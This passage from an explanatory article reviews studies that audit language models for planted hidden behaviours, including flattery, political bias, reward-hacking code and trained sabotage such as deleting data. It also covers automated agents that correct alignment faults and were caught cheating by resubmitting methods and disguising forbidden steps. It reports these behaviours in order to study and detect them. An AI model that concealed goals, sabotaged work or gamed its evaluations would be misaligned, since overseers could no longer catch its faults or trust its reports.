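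The descriptions can contain false details, such as a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check them by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

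### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

These results all concern one model with one objective. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but nobody else's. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total.

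An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, audited each target model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. The agent ended each run by listing ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour. This criterion is lenient, since a human reader would still have to pick the right guess out of ten.

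The agent could always chat with the model. Sometimes it could also write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue (prefilling), have the model write the user's message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text outside any conversation (text completion). In the "assisted" versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent and returned all the results.

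| Tool added to chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

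Some effects were much larger than these averages. One model argued against the regulation of AI whenever specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent discovered it in eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. Assisted prefilling and assisted text completion led to success in 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, so these figures may overstate how well all the tools work.

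User sampling has the model write a user's message. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. With the assisted version of this tool, the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions of the model trained less strongly against confessing, while none of the interpretability tools helped.

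Like the planted defects in image classifiers, the planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. The main results all come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. A language model read the tool's output and judged whether it contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Some tools passed this test but did not improve the agent's success rate, which they call a "tool-to-agent gap".

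Part of the gap came from agents not making full use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never called it. When they had prefilling, they often used it to make the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with only chat, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which led agents to follow false leads.

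Agents also failed to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers to the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

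The gap exists partly because the judge knew the planted behaviour and only had to recognise it in the output, while the agent had to think of it first, like Adebayo and colleagues' tester who doesn't know that hospital tags are the problem. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It reports that they retrieved hidden behaviour in more favourable conditions, when the researchers asked suitable questions. In AuditBench, such oracles were among the best interpretability tools, but they beat chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. Toolmakers who test only whether the evidence is present will probably overestimate how much their tool helps someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

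### One person with an agent's transcripts

Companies already use automated auditors before releasing models. In Anthropic's tool Petri, an auditor agent generates a scenario from a short instruction and exchanges messages with the model under test. It can simulate the results of the model's tool calls or rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much a person adds to this. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two others without this training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

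He identified all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would manage once in 32 tries. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the two others. Without him, the automated audit would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores and summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged sabotage, but this information got lost when software combined them. Suppose that 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The overall average is

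(20 × 9 + 2,080 × 3) / 2,100 = 3.06

which nobody would notice. The researcher found the evidence by sorting the transcripts by score and reading those at the top.

The test involved one auditor and one set of models, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection. The models' sabotage also showed in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic. A saboteur that recognised the test and behaved well during it could have been much harder to catch.

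An automated audit also depends on the material the auditor has. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports this in a study that gave only some auditors a real codebase for their scenarios. A low score may therefore reflect the scenarios rather than the model.

### Agents that correct known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the next task, correcting known faults. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small language model in runs of about half an hour, and read each other's results. The agents continued until their results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

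For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k). A method that scores 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third gets 0 overall, while one that scores 0.3 on all three gets 0.3. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

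The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they mostly did well in audits with Petri. As a baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

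Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. This was a serious handicap because an idea scored zero if it failed on one benchmark or damaged general abilities. On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero.

The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will average about 8 points above their true value. With about four human ideas per fault, the same effect adds only about 3 points. The effect is too small to explain a gap of 65 points, but it matters where the results are closer. A fairer test would give people the same feedback and computing time as the agents.

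Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the results. The agents in both groups began by reading the published research, so the comparison does not show that they could do without people's knowledge.

The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trials. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. The paper reports no methods from these trials. However, the monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it may miss the same things they do.

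People named the faults and chose the benchmarks before the agents began. An audit for a hidden objective has to start without either, so success at this task is weak evidence that agents can find a fault nobody has described.

### Designing for agents and for the people who check them

Most of the tools in the earlier cases were designed for a practitioner who looks at a chart and decides what to ask next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". If an agent interprets the outputs instead, short, filtered text and a program that tries many prompts at once may help more than clearer colours or a better dashboard. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoder in several steps before an agent could use it. They think such support may matter less as agents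 improve, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are already available.

Toolmakers can also test designs cheaply on agents. Hundreds of runs can show whether a tool raises the success rate, which a study with a dozen practitioners can't. But a tool that helps an agent may be useless to a person who can't read hundreds of outputs, and a display that people find clear may not help an agent, so toolmakers who want to help both have to test their designs on people as well as agents.

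The practitioner's job changes too, from examining a model to checking an agent's report on it. The saboteur audit suggests that a tool for this job should let practitioners go from a summary to the transcripts behind it and make rare, serious cases easy to find. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a similar tool, a dashboard that shows the original conversation, the human auditor's report and the software's assessment together. When the two assessments disagree, the dashboard keeps both instead of merging them into one label.

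Chen and colleagues made their agents write a short paper on each method before seeing any results, so that people could understand what an agent had tried and the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. These papers are also explanations for experts, but of the agent's work rather than the model's behaviour. A second monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected it if the two did not match.

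A paper can describe its code accurately and still rest on a mistaken idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers could test how well practitioners catch such errors by giving them a mix of sound agent reports and reports with planted errors, then counting how many of each the practitioners reject.
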